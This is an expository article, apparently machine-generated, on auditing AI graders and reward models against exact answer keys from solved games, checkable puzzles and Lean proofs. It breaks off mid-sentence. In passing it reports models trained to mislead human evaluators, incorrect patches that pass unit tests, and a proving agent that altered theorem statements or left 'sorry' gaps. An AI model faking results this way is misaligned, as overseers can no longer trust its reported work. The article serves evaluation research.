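# Using exactly solved domains to audit how AI evaluators and judges score agents

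## What is audited, and what counts as an exactly solved domain

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading the results until it gives a final reply. Developers run agents too often for people to read all the results, so they use other AI models for much of the scoring. Any model that scores an agent's work is a grader. Graders make mistakes, and those mistakes distort anything that depends on the scores, such as leaderboards and training runs.

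An audit measures how often a grader errs and in which direction, so the auditor needs the correct verdicts from a source other than the grader. People usually supply them, but in a few areas a program can. For example, a program can determine with certainty whether a chess position with six pieces is a win, whether a filled sudoku grid obeys the rules, or whether a formal proof is valid. An exactly solved domain is a set of tasks in which a program, such as a proof checker, can determine the correct verdict for every item used. Those verdicts and the program that produces them form the answer key.

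### How graders score a run

A grader works from some or all of the trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions, observations and final reply during a run. In one example from the simulated customer-support desk in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a customer asks for a refund. The agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, and then pays without running the eligibility check that the written procedure requires. The correct verdict is that the run is faulty, even though the amount is right and the closing message is identical to the one from a correct run.

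An LLM judge is a language model prompted to give a verdict, score or preference on another system's output. Mohammadi gave one judge only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged both the faulty run and the correct version because the text it received was the same for both. A simple tally of caught faults would count the first flag as a catch, even though the judge had not detected the fault. When given every step and told to check each one, the same model flagged only the faulty run.

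A reward model is trained to output a score, which developers then use to train another model or to choose among its outputs. Mohammadi tested none, but their form is simple enough for the audit to carry over. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) writes an outcome reward model as *r* = *R*(*p*, *τ*), where *p* is the problem, *τ* is the whole trajectory and *r* is a single number. The refund run would get one score, with no sign of where it went wrong. Developers often train such models on pairs of responses in which one is preferred. That training determines only the difference between two scores, so a score of 0.8 on its own is not a pass or a fail. An auditor has to set a threshold or test the model on pairs.

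A process reward model scores each step in light of the steps before it, *r*ᵢ = *R*(*p*, *τ*₁…*τ*ᵢ₋₁, *τ*ᵢ), so the five-step refund run would get five scores. Whether the payment should get a low score depends on what the model's developers trained it to predict. Liu and colleagues explain that some step labels record whether the step is correct in itself, and others record how much the step contributes to a correct final answer. The payment breaks the procedure because the check was skipped, but the run still ends with the right refund. A high score for the payment would therefore be an error for a model trained on the first kind of label but reasonable for one trained on the second.

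A grader's name is not a reliable guide to what it reads or returns, so an audit should record both. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which trains agents for software engineering, uses a "process reward model" that reads a finished run and returns one score between 0 and 1. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate phones, describes a prompted LLM judge that rates each action +1 if necessary, 0 if harmless but useless, and −1 if it takes the task off course. True process reward models for agents were still rare in mid-2026; *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that most work on them had been in mathematics.

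### Why agreement with people is a weak test

Researchers usually check an AI grader by comparing its verdicts with human ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges on commercial transaction agents, objects that this research measures whether a judge ranks like a human but not what the judge misses. The objection is a good one, and the problem starts with the human verdicts, which can themselves be wrong.

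People make more mistakes when the work they are judging is persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how well human evaluators judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model towards responses people prefer. On a question-answering task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% before the training to 58.5% after it. A grader that always agreed with them would have been wrong on more than half of the trained model's answers.

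Human annotators also disagree with each other. *Judging the Judges* (2026) showed two annotators 30 pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human annotators on whether a model had given in to pressure. Agreement between the humans, corrected for chance, was 0.395 on a scale where 1 is perfect; agreement between human and judge was 0.405 to 0.469. The study concludes that ambiguous items, rather than any systematic failure of the judge, caused most of the error. That may well be right, but the comparison used 30 items and had no independently known answers, so it cannot distinguish an ambiguous item from one that somebody got wrong. Elangovan and colleagues, cited in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*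 (2026), found that uncertain labels like these can make a machine look human-level.

Preferences that human and LLM judges share are the more awkward problem, because they produce agreement. According to earlier work cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), fake references and rich formatting sway both kinds of judge. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared several such preferences in reward models with those of humans and found that the two matched most closely in favoring structured responses. If a person and a grader both accept the same wrong answer because it is well formatted, that counts as a success in an agreement study.

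Human labels can still be useful. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that people's disagreement on contested questions, such as what counts as hate speech, carries information that a uniform machine verdict would lose. The argument for using known answers applies only to questions of correctness.

On those questions, a judge that disagrees with the exact answer key is wrong. Mohammadi attributes the error to the judge or to what the judge could see, since no annotator is involved. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to single responses, pairing an objectively correct answer with an incorrect one.

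The key and the grader must answer the same question. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), they did not. Its automatic labels recorded whether an answer had repeated one planted falsehood, while the judges were told to flag any factual error. Reviewers checked 25 apparent false alarms and found no genuine ones. In 22 cases the judge had caught a different, real error, in two the label was wrong, and one case remained unclear.

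### Counting the errors

With a suitable key, every verdict falls into one of four cells. The counts below follow from the rates Mohammadi reports across 400 runs for the judge that read only the request and the reply.

| | Judge passes the run | Judge fails the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run is correct** | 67 | 33 (false rejections) | 100 |
| **Run is faulty** | 116 (false acceptances) | 184 | 300 |

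The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong work that the judge passes, 116 out of 300 or 38.7%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct work that it fails, 33%. Sensitivity is the share of correct work that it accepts (0.67), and specificity is the share of wrong work that it rejects (0.613). All four divide by a row total, the number of correct runs or the number of wrong ones. Dividing by a column total instead gives the share of passed runs that were faulty, 63%, but that figure mostly reflects a test set in which three in four runs were faulty.

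Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950, combines the two rates:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

J is 0.283 for this judge. A perfect grader scores 1. A grader that passes 70% of good work and 70% of bad work has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, so it scores 0. A negative value means that the verdicts mislead, according to *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for LLM judges because it does not depend on the mix of good and bad work. Plain accuracy depends on that mix, so when 90% of the work is correct, a grader that passes everything is 90% accurate even though its J is 0. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which estimates the true pass rate from a grader's raw pass rate, divides by J.

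J weights both kinds of error equally, but users may not. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge of code merges against human labels and found that it accepted no bad merges but rejected 35% of the acceptable ones, which gives a J of about 0.65. A judge that rejected no acceptable merges but accepted 35% of the bad ones would have the same J and would inflate every score it produced, which is why the study calls a false acceptance the fatal error. J can also overstate the skill of a grader that reacts to the type of task. When Mohammadi compared each faulty run with its own clean original, the reply-only judge's margin shrank from 0.283 to 0.163, because part of its apparent skill came from flagging some kinds of request more than others, whether or not the run was faulty.

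Papers differ in which case they count as positive. The definitions above treat correct work as positive, as do the merge study and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in the automatic checkers that supply training rewards. Mohammadi treats a fault as positive and so reports a sensitivity of 0.613 and a specificity of 0.67 for the same counts. *UDHRBench* (2026), on human rights, likewise treats a violation as positive. One of its judges, Fanar, was lenient in one setting, where it produced about fourteen false negatives for each false positive, and each false negative was a violation it let through. Under the convention used here, the same ratio would describe a harsh grader. Converting such figures to this convention means swapping sensitivity with specificity and reading "false negative" as false acceptance, which leaves J unchanged.

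### Which solved games can label any position

Games are the oldest source of exact answer keys, but "solved" has several meanings, and most are too weak for an audit. The standard terms describe three grades of solution. *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (Müller, 2023) traces these terms to Victor Allis's 1994 thesis.

A game is ultra-weakly solved when the result of perfect play is known but a strategy for achieving it is not. John Nash proved in 1952 that the first player can always win Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, on any square board, but his proof doesn't give the winning moves. A weakly solved game also has a known strategy that achieves the result from the starting position. Checkers is weakly solved. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that perfect play leads to a draw, after computations that began in 1989.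 A strongly solved game has a known result for every position that can arise. Awari, a sowing game with about 889 billion reachable positions, is strongly solved, as is Connect Four, for which *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) produced an 89.6-gigabyte table of wins, draws and losses.

Only a strong solution can label any position an auditor might pick. Agents make mistakes, and an auditor most wants a verdict on the positions that follow. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their proof may not show how to win after a player makes a losing mistake. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) proposes a grade between weak and strong, covering positions that can arise while one side plays optimally. That helps with an agent that errs against a perfect opponent, but not with two agents that both err.

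An audit can also use a game in which only some positions are strongly solved. The checkers project strongly solved every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion of them. Chess as a whole is unsolved, but exact tables cover endgames of up to seven pieces. The answer key can also be computed on demand instead of stored in a table. For the small board game Collapsi, the solver in *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) takes about 0.4 milliseconds to solve a position, including positions that follow poor moves.

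Researchers have long used such keys to audit players. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller checked two leading chess engines against endgame tables, counting as a mistake any move that changed the outcome under perfect play. When the engines chose moves by neural network alone, without search, Stockfish erred in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. An auditor can use the same tables to test a grader by showing it a move, asking whether the move was a mistake, and checking its answer against the tables.

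### Three families of domain

Puzzles and formal proofs offer the same kind of certainty about different things.

| Family | What the program certifies | Level | What it leaves uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly solved games and endgames | The result of a position under perfect play, and so whether a move worsens it | Move, outcome | The agent's reasons for the move; which of several equally good moves is hardest to answer |
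| Puzzles with a sound checker | That a finished answer meets every stated constraint | Outcome; also step, if a solver can test partial solutions | Whether valid reasoning led to the answer |
| Formal proofs | That the proof establishes the formal statement | Outcome, formal step | Whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem |

Audits can go wrong in the last column without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent reaches the right answer to a puzzle through bad reasoning and a grader fails it. For Gupta and Joshi, whether the grader erred depends on what the designer meant to reward. The grader was wrong if only the answer counts, but right if the reasoning counts, which the answer key doesn't cover. They make a similar point about Lean, a widely used proof checker, which certifies a proof of the formal statement but can't check whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

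The table excludes ordinary programming tasks, although a program scores them too, because unit tests run code on a limited set of inputs and can pass code that is wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, an automated attacker found known-incorrect patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark for software agents. Mohammadi's support desk is unusual because its rule checker misses two of the six fault types, so the labels come from how Mohammadi made the runs. A script produces a correct run, and a second program inserts one known fault.

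An audit then takes these steps, in order:

1. Choose a domain in which a program can settle every item at the level the grader scores: outcome, move or step.
2. Check the answer key before trusting it against the grader.
3. Build a calibration set, meaning items with known correct verdicts, from both correct runs and runs with known faults.
4. Run the grader on it with the same prompt and the same view of the trajectory that it has in real use.
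5. Count false acceptances and false rejections separately, and attach a margin of error to each rate.
6. Use those rates to correct the scores that the grader gave to agents.
7. Decide how far the result applies to tasks that have no exact answer.

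## Taking correct verdicts from solved games and checkable puzzles

In a strongly solved game, a program can mark any move in any position as correct or mistaken by using a table of results. These tables usually come from retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backwards. A short program can check a finished puzzle against the rules without a table, but marking the steps along the way takes a solver. Published work has mostly used these verdicts to count the errors of systems that play or solve, and much less often those of systems that grade.

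### Working backwards from finished games

In retrograde analysis, a position is the arrangement of the pieces together with whose turn it is, and each label gives the result for the player to move. For a chess ending, the procedure has five steps:

1. List every legal position with the chosen pieces.
2. Label the positions in which the game is over. A checkmate is a loss and a stalemate is a draw.
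3. Go back one move. A position is a win if at least one legal move leads to a loss for the opponent, and a loss if every legal move leads to a win for the opponent.
4. Repeat step 3 until a whole pass adds no new labels.
5. Label everything that remains a draw, because neither player can force a win from it.

A capture or a pawn promotion changes the pieces on the board, so the program has to solve the resulting endings first and look up their labels. All the labels also depend on step 2, which programs can get wrong. For example, the game environment in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese chess, reported one checkmate as a stalemate.

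To find the correct moves, the program looks up in the table the position each legal move leads to, and keeps the moves that preserve the best available result. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, a study of the chess engine Leela, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) call a move a mistake if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Every other move is correct, even if a quicker win was available.

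A computer can solve tic-tac-toe and small games of Nim this way in moments. Complete tables also exist for awari, Connect Four and chess endings with up to seven pieces. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) cites Victor Allis's 1988 master's thesis, which showed that the first player can force a win in Connect Four. Checkers has complete tables only for positions with ten or fewer pieces, so an auditor using checkers should start from those positions.

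### A worked example in Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more objects from one of several piles. Under normal play, whoever takes the last object wins. Suppose the piles hold 1, 3, 5 and 6 objects.

Each pile can hold anything from zero up to its starting size, so there are 2 × 4 × 6 × 7 = 336 positions to label. The empty table is a loss for the player to move, since the opponent has just taken the last object. Working backwards from there gives 44 losses and 292 wins.

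Nim also has a shortcut to the same labels, which is to write the piles in binary and add each column without carrying, so that two 1s make 0. The piles here are 001, 011, 101 and 110, and their sum is 001. A position is a loss exactly when this sum is 0. The empty table has a sum of 0, and any move from a position with sum 0 changes one pile and so makes the sum nonzero. From a nonzero sum, the player can always get back to 0 by picking a pile that has a 1 in the sum's leftmost nonzero column and flipping that pile's digits wherever the sum has a 1, which always makes the pile smaller.

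Here the sum is 1, so a winning move has to flip the last binary digit of one pile and make the pile smaller. The piles of 1, 3 and 5 can become 0, 2 and 4, but the pile of 6 would have to grow to 7. Exactly 3 of the 15 legal moves win.

| Pile | Objects taken | Binary sum afterwards | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Correct |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Correct |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 2 | Mistake |
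| 5 | 1 | 0 | Correct |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 7, 6, 5 or 4 | Mistake |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 | Mistake |

An auditor can use this table to check a grader's verdict on any move. Suppose an agent takes the whole pile of 6 and explains that removing the biggest pile gives it control of the game. Passing this move would be a false acceptance, because the opponent can then take 3 from the pile of 5 and win. If the grader fails an agent for taking one object from the pile of 5, it makes a false rejection.

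### Why the key has to list every best move

Many solvers return a single best move. If the answer key in the Nim example contained only that move, it would omit two of the three winning moves, and a grader that correctly accepted those two would appear to have made two false acceptances.

Counting a fixed number of a solver's top moves as correct is no better. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared language models' Connect Four moves with a solver's top three, and 83.1% of the moves by OpenAI's o1 were among them. A Connect Four player has up to seven possible moves. The top three include two mistakes if only one move wins, and they leave out two correct moves if five win. The measure may be good enough for ranking players, but it isn't good enough for checking a grader's verdicts.

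An audit of graders should leave out positions where no move can be a mistake, or a grader will get credit for passing whatever move was played. In Nim with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, for example, the binary sum is 0, so all 16 first moves lose. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) marked language models' moves exactly in tic-tac-toe and Nim and left such positions out of the count.

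The definition of a mistake also misses failure to make progress. A chess player who shuffles pieces back and forth in a won ending can keep the position theoretically won without ever winning. Haque and colleagues leave open how often an engine would do this long enough to draw under the fifty-move rule, which applies after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. An auditor who cares about progress can use tables that also store the number of moves to checkmate, and ask the grader about progress separately.

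The winner of a game is a poor substitute for labels on the moves. Rada and Lisý had each model play 100 games of Nim against each opponent, starting with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 and moving first in half the games. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made no mistakes against a perfect opponent but lost the 50 games in which it moved first, because the first player can't win from that position against perfect play. GPT-5 nano won 96 of 100 games against an opponent that moved at random, but against the perfect opponent it lost 6 of the 50 games it could have won. Labels based on who won would have failed Gemini in 50 games it played perfectly and passed most of GPT-5 nano's games whether or not they contained mistakes. The label for a whole game should record whether the agent made any mistake, regardless of who won.

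### Game programs measured against perfect play

John Romein and Henri Bal solved awari in 2002. According to Sadmine and colleagues, Romein and Bal then used the solution to evaluate two world-champion-level programs from the 2000 Computer Olympiad.

Haque and colleagues did the same for Leela in three- and four-piece chess endings. They listed every distinct legal position, kept those where the choice of move could change the result, and checked Leela's move in each against the tables. They tested a strong neural network and a weak one that had barely begun training, each with and without a search of 400 simulations per move.

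The six four-piece endings contained 20.6 million positions. Without search, the weak network made 2,061,880 mistakes, or 10%, and the strong one made 47,581, or 0.23%. With search, the strong network made 714, about one in every 29,000 positions. No panel of human experts could find errors that rare. Finding the remaining faults in a grader that is nearly always right would also require an exact answer key of this kind.

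Overall error rates can still hide large differences between types of position. In the ending of queen against rook, Sadmine and colleagues found that Stockfish's network, playing without search, erred in 0.96% of the won positions and 9.6% of the drawn ones. The combined rate was only 1.4% because about 5% of the positions were draws. They also used the tables to look for situations that caused trouble. In queen and rook against pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87% of the winning positions that Stockfish misplayed, compared with 57.5% of those it played correctly. An auditor can break down a grader's errors in the same way.

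These studies grade the moves an engine chose, which only partly tests how well it evaluates positions. One example in Haque and colleagues comes closer to testing the evaluation itself. Leela's network gives each position a value, much as a reward model gives a response a score. In one winning position, it gave 0.91 to a king move that only draws and 0.85 to a king move that wins, so a developer who selected moves by that value alone would have chosen the draw. Search did not correct the choice until about 12,000 simulations.

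### Language models as chess evaluators

Chess has no exact table for positions with more than seven pieces. Studies of language models that evaluate chess therefore take some of their labels from the rules and others from Stockfish. The rules determine exactly whether a position is legal or whether a queen attacks a given square. Stockfish's evaluation, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns), is only an estimate, though a very good one. The same study often uses both. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), for example, has 1,100 questions about the rules, with exact answers, and another set that treats Stockfish's evaluation of the position as the correct answer.

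Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested chess evaluations without knowing the true value of any position. They asked six language models to evaluate a position and then a transformed version of it. For example, if the two sides swap colors, the rules of chess imply that the evaluation should keep its size and change its sign, so no engine is needed to check it. The model with the smallest average gap, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was still off by 199 centipawns, or about two pawns, over the pairs it scored normally.

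The models did much worse when the board was rotated 180 degrees. In positions without pawns or castling rights, the rotation leaves the value unchanged, but no model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs. The six models received 3,000 queries about rotated positions, all of them legal. They made factual errors that don't depend on judging who stands better: in 1,324 cases they replied that the position was illegal or impossible, and in 818 cases they reported more than one king on the same side.

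The symmetry tests are not fully exact. In 223 of the 500 rotated pairs, the original position had castling rights that the rotated one could not have, so the two were not strictly equivalent. Hu and colleagues kept such a pair only if Stockfish gave both positions nearly the same evaluation, so these pairs still depend on an engine's estimate. Mirroring the board from left to right had the same problem in 349 pairs. Consistency is also a weak requirement, because a model that rated every position equal would pass all the symmetry tests.

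For that reason they included illegal positions, such as boards with two white kings, where the right response was to refuse. Refusal rates ranged from 44.2% for DeepSeek Chat to 96.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only the accuracy ranking, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with an average difference of 330 centipawns from Stockfish, depends wholly on an estimate. The models date from late 2025, and five of the six ran without extended reasoning, so the failure rates are probably out of date, but the tests would work equally well on a current grader.

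In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) directly studied LLM judges of written commentary on chess moves. Their system, ACT-Eval, splits a commentary into small claims, and an LLM judge checks each claim with chess tools. If the commentary says that a queen on e4 attacks the bishop on b4, the judge can request a list of the squares the queen attacks. They also tested an earlier LLM judge on the same commentaries, with engine analysis but without these tools. ACT-Eval found that at least half the checkable claims were wrong in 264 of the 500 commentaries. The earlier judge gave 39.8% of those 264 at least 4 out of 5 for relevance.

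That comparison checks one judge against another, not against an exact key. The tools return exact facts about the board, but an LLM still chooses which tool to call and interprets the result, and Hebbar and colleagues document cases where it misread correct output. They also tested the judge on 29 claims that four experienced players had all confidently marked wrong. The judge missed 21% of these with tools and 48% without. The sample is small and the labels come from people, but the gap is large enough to suggest that tools help a good deal.

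Labels for the quality of a move are on softer ground. Hebbar and colleagues convert Stockfish's evaluation *c* into an estimated chance of winning, using a formula from the chess site Lichess that simplifies to:

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368*c*))

A move that loses more than 20 percentage points is bad, and one that loses 10 or less is good. They excluded the moves in between as too uncertain. A move that drops the evaluation from 0 to −100 centipawns loses about 9 points, so it counts as good. But, as they acknowledge, giving up 100 centipawns in a level position can turn a draw into a loss. In an ending with exact tables, a move that did so would be a mistake, and a grader would be right to flag it.

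Those labels can still reveal a poor evaluator. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticized 39 of 265 moves, while 41 of the 265 were bad by Stockfish's labels. The reported F1 score of 12.5 implies that only five of the criticized moves were bad. GPT-5.4 criticized 12% of the bad moves and 15% of the good ones, which gives a J of about −0.03. With access to the engine, it criticized all 41 bad moves and only two good ones. As Hebbar and colleagues point out, this improvement mainly shows that a model can use engine evidence, since the labels came from an engine too.

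### An audit that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have audited LLM judges on a strongly solved game. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) nearly had the means to do so in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* They had a solver that computes near-perfect strategies for a small poker game, and they used an LLM judge to score players' reasoning. They compared the judge with human ratings on 20 professional-style examples, but all of these scored full marks, so the comparison can't show how often the judge passes bad work. They could have used the solver and an equity calculator, which computes a hand's chance of winning, to add examples with known errors, at least for the factual part of the score.

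Using solved games to audit graders is therefore a proposal, supported by studies of its components. The engine studies show that tables can mark millions of moves, and Rada and Lisý show that exact marking works for moves made by language models.

The choice of game matters because a judge can easily grade a game it can solve itself. The strongest models that Rada and Lisý tested, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, played Nim perfectly and tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. They lost all 30 of their Connect Four games against a moderately strong search program, after about ten moves each on average. Newer models may do better, but Connect Four and chess endings still look like harder tests than Nim.

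Rewording the game would also show whether a grader depends on having seen it before. In one of Rada and Lisý's disguises, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe on a magic square, so the same answer key applies. In a harder version, with 5 added to every number, GPT-5 nano's share of correct moves fell from 88.0% to 78.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rose from 95.6% to 99.1%. Disguising the game could likewise hurt some graders and not others.

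### GPT-4 as a checker of puzzles

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) counted a language model's errors in grading puzzle solutions against an exact key in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*. They asked GPT-4 to solve problems and then, in a separate query, to say whether each proposed solution was correct. The results are dated because they used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, but the design is still a good template for an audit.

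There were three kinds of problem. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and an algebra program can evaluate the answer. In graph coloring, the solver colors the points of a network so that no two connected points match, and a short loop over the connections can check the coloring. In planning, the solver lists the actions that take a described world from its starting state to a goal, and a program called VAL checks that each action is possible and that the plan reaches the goal. One set of planning problems involved stacking blocks (Blocksworld), and a second set disguised the same domain with unrelated words (Mystery Blocksworld).

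| Problem | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 320 of 3,071 (10.4%) | 213 of 1,029 (20.7%) | 87.0% | 0.69 |
| Graph coloring | 25 of 382 (6.5%) | 113 of 118 (95.8%) | 72.4% | −0.02 |
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (18.6%) | 24 of 155 (15.5%) | 82.4% | 0.66 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97.1%) | 79.6% | 0.02 |

The paper reports an accuracy of 71.8% for Blocksworld, but its error counts give the 82.4% shown here. The J values follow from the same counts.

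In graph coloring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected almost every proposed answer. Its accuracy looks respectable only because most of those answers were wrong. A program that rejected every graph coloring would have been right 76.4% of the time, more often than GPT-4. The two planning rows are the most informative comparison because the underlying logic is the same. GPT-4 rejected 15.5% of the correct plans written in ordinary words and 97.1% of those in the disguised wording.

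These errors mattered when GPT-4 used its own verdicts to decide whether to try again. In graph coloring, it solved 16% of the problems at the first attempt but only 2% after up to 15 rounds of checking itself, because it kept rejecting correct answers. With a sound checker that only marked answers right or wrong, it solved 38%. More detailed feedback from the checker added little in most of the domains, with the exception of Blocksworld. There, self-checking raised the success rate from 40% to 55%, the checker's right-or-wrong verdicts raised it to 60%, and feedback identifying the first error raised it to 87%.

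An evaluator's verdict can also contradict its own reasoning. Given Game of 24 answers that were all correct, GPT-4 calculated the value as 24 in 81.6% of cases but marked only 79.1% as correct, so it rejected some answers after doing the arithmetic properly. An auditor who records only the verdict would miss this, but the same checker can grade both the verdict and the arithmetic.

The direction of the errors also varied between studies. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Self-critiquing in LLMs solving Planning Tasks*, an earlier workshop paper that also used GPT-4, reported that the model passed a notable number of wrong plans. In the later study, the bigger problem in most domains was that the model rejected correct answers. An audit that counted only one kind of error could have missed the problem in either study.

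A newer paper, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), also has a model check Blocksworld plans. One of its prompts asks the model to work through the plan and finish with one of three fixed verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached. This change is useful for an audit because a plan can fail either by including an impossible action or by running to the end without reaching the goal. VAL distinguishes these two failures, so an auditor could count the grader's errors on each.

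### Labels for single steps

A process reward model scores each step, so auditing one requires a verdict on each step. In pencil puzzles such as sudoku, a step can break no rule and still be wrong, so checking for broken rules is not enough. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) contains 62,231 puzzles of 94 kinds, each with a single solution that a solver has confirmed. After every move, a program reports any broken rule and the cells involved.

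A digit placed in a sudoku can be wrong even if it repeats nothing in its row, column or block, because it can make the puzzle impossible to finish. Conversely, in norinori, where shaded cells must come in adjacent pairs, the first cell of a correct pair breaks the rule until the player shades the second. An auditor who only checked the rules would therefore accept some wrong steps and reject some correct ones. When a puzzle has a unique solution, a better test is whether the digit or shaded cell appears in it. If a puzzle has several solutions, the auditor has to run a solver after each step to see whether any of them is still possible.

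Planning problems allow finer labels. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) uses 14,714 of them to produce 984,974 labeled steps for training process reward models. A planning problem has states, actions, a starting state and a goal, and each action leads from one state to exactly one other. At each state, the paper's program draws several actions at random, including impossible ones, labels each and writes it out as a sentence. It then takes the best action and repeats the process from the next state until it reaches the goal.

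A planner supplies the labels. It finds a shortest plan from any state, using a search that never overestimates the remaining distance and so never settles for a plan that is too long. The program sorts each action into one of five categories:

| Category | What the program establishes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executable | The action is impossible in this state | 0 |
| Dead end | The goal is out of reach afterwards | 0.25 |
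| Backtracking | The best plan afterwards returns to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Suboptimal | The action is possible but belongs to no shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Optimal | The action belongs to at least one shortest plan | 1 |

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Pushing a box into a wall is non-executable, and pushing one into a corner with no marked square is a dead end, because the player can't get it out. The definition of an optimal action allows for several equally good actions, as the answer key for a solved game should.

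The planning problem determines each action's category exactly, but it doesn't determine the score for each category, such as 0.25 for a dead end. Many users would rank a dead end below an impossible action, which the environment might simply refuse, so a grader that gives a dead end 0.1 is not wrong. An auditor should test whether the grader separates the categories that matter, for instance whether it scores dead ends below optimal steps.

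Pisano and Navigli also tested existing process reward models against their labels. This is one of the few audits of graders in an exactly solved domain. Each model had to find the first wrong step in a solution or mark the solution as correct. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on human-labeled mathematics accepted every correct solution but found the first error in only 0.8% of the faulty ones. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted no correct solutions and found the first error in only 12.9% of the faulty ones. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 68.2% of the correct solutions and found the first error in 32.5% of the faulty ones.

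Further training on planning steps raised that last model's scores to 86.0% and 99.1%. On Rooms, a planning domain left out of the new training data, the retrained model accepted 98.9% of the correct solutions and found the first error in 83.1% of the faulty ones. It had therefore learned more than how to check the particular puzzles it was retrained on.

The original models' low scores may partly reflect their training in mathematics, where a step is usually wrong because it is false. If the test counts a legal detour as an error, a model trained to look for false statements could reasonably accept it. On faulty solutions, models also got credit only for locating the error exactly, so those percentages do not convert directly into false acceptance rates. The steps were template sentences, less natural than the reasoning that language models produce, so part of what the retrained model learned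 may have been how to read them.

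## Taking correct verdicts from formal proofs

Mathematical proofs give graders longer and more natural reasoning to judge than game moves or puzzle steps do. Lean can certify a proof written in its own formal language, but agents mostly write proofs in ordinary prose, and most graders read prose too. To use Lean's verdict as an answer key, an auditor has to match each piece of prose to formal text with the same meaning. No program can check that match exactly, so errors in the key tend to come from mismatches.

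### What Lean certifies

A Lean user writes a formal statement, then a series of commands, called tactics, that build a proof of it. Lean expands both into a fully explicit form, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from its hypotheses and Lean's axioms, regardless of how convincing the proof looks to a reader.

An auditor needs two more checks when the proof comes from an agent. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and records the gap as an extra axiom, so the auditor has to inspect the axioms. The auditor also has to compare the statement with the original, because the agent may have changed it. In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that compares a submitted statement with a locked original. They altered 50 theorem statements, mostly making them false, and asked an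 agent based on Qwen3.5-122B to prove them. In 13 of 200 runs, the agent returned a file with a changed statement or a leftover "sorry", and the tool rejected all 13 files.

A rejection from Lean proves much less than an acceptance. A tactic can fail because the claim is false, because the writer chose the wrong lemma, or because the goal was too hard for an automatic prover. Showing in Lean that a claim is false requires a proof of its negation, such as a checked counterexample.

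Lean doesn't assess the quality of a proof either. In *ProofJudge*, Caldwell (2026) had six LLM judges score earlier and accepted versions of 218 contributions to Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. The judges preferred the accepted version in 63.5% to 80.8% of cases, but each judge reversed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts when run again. The study treated the reviewers' preference as the correct answer, which Lean can't confirm.

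### How LeanPRM labels prose

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) link prose to formal text by having one model write both at once:

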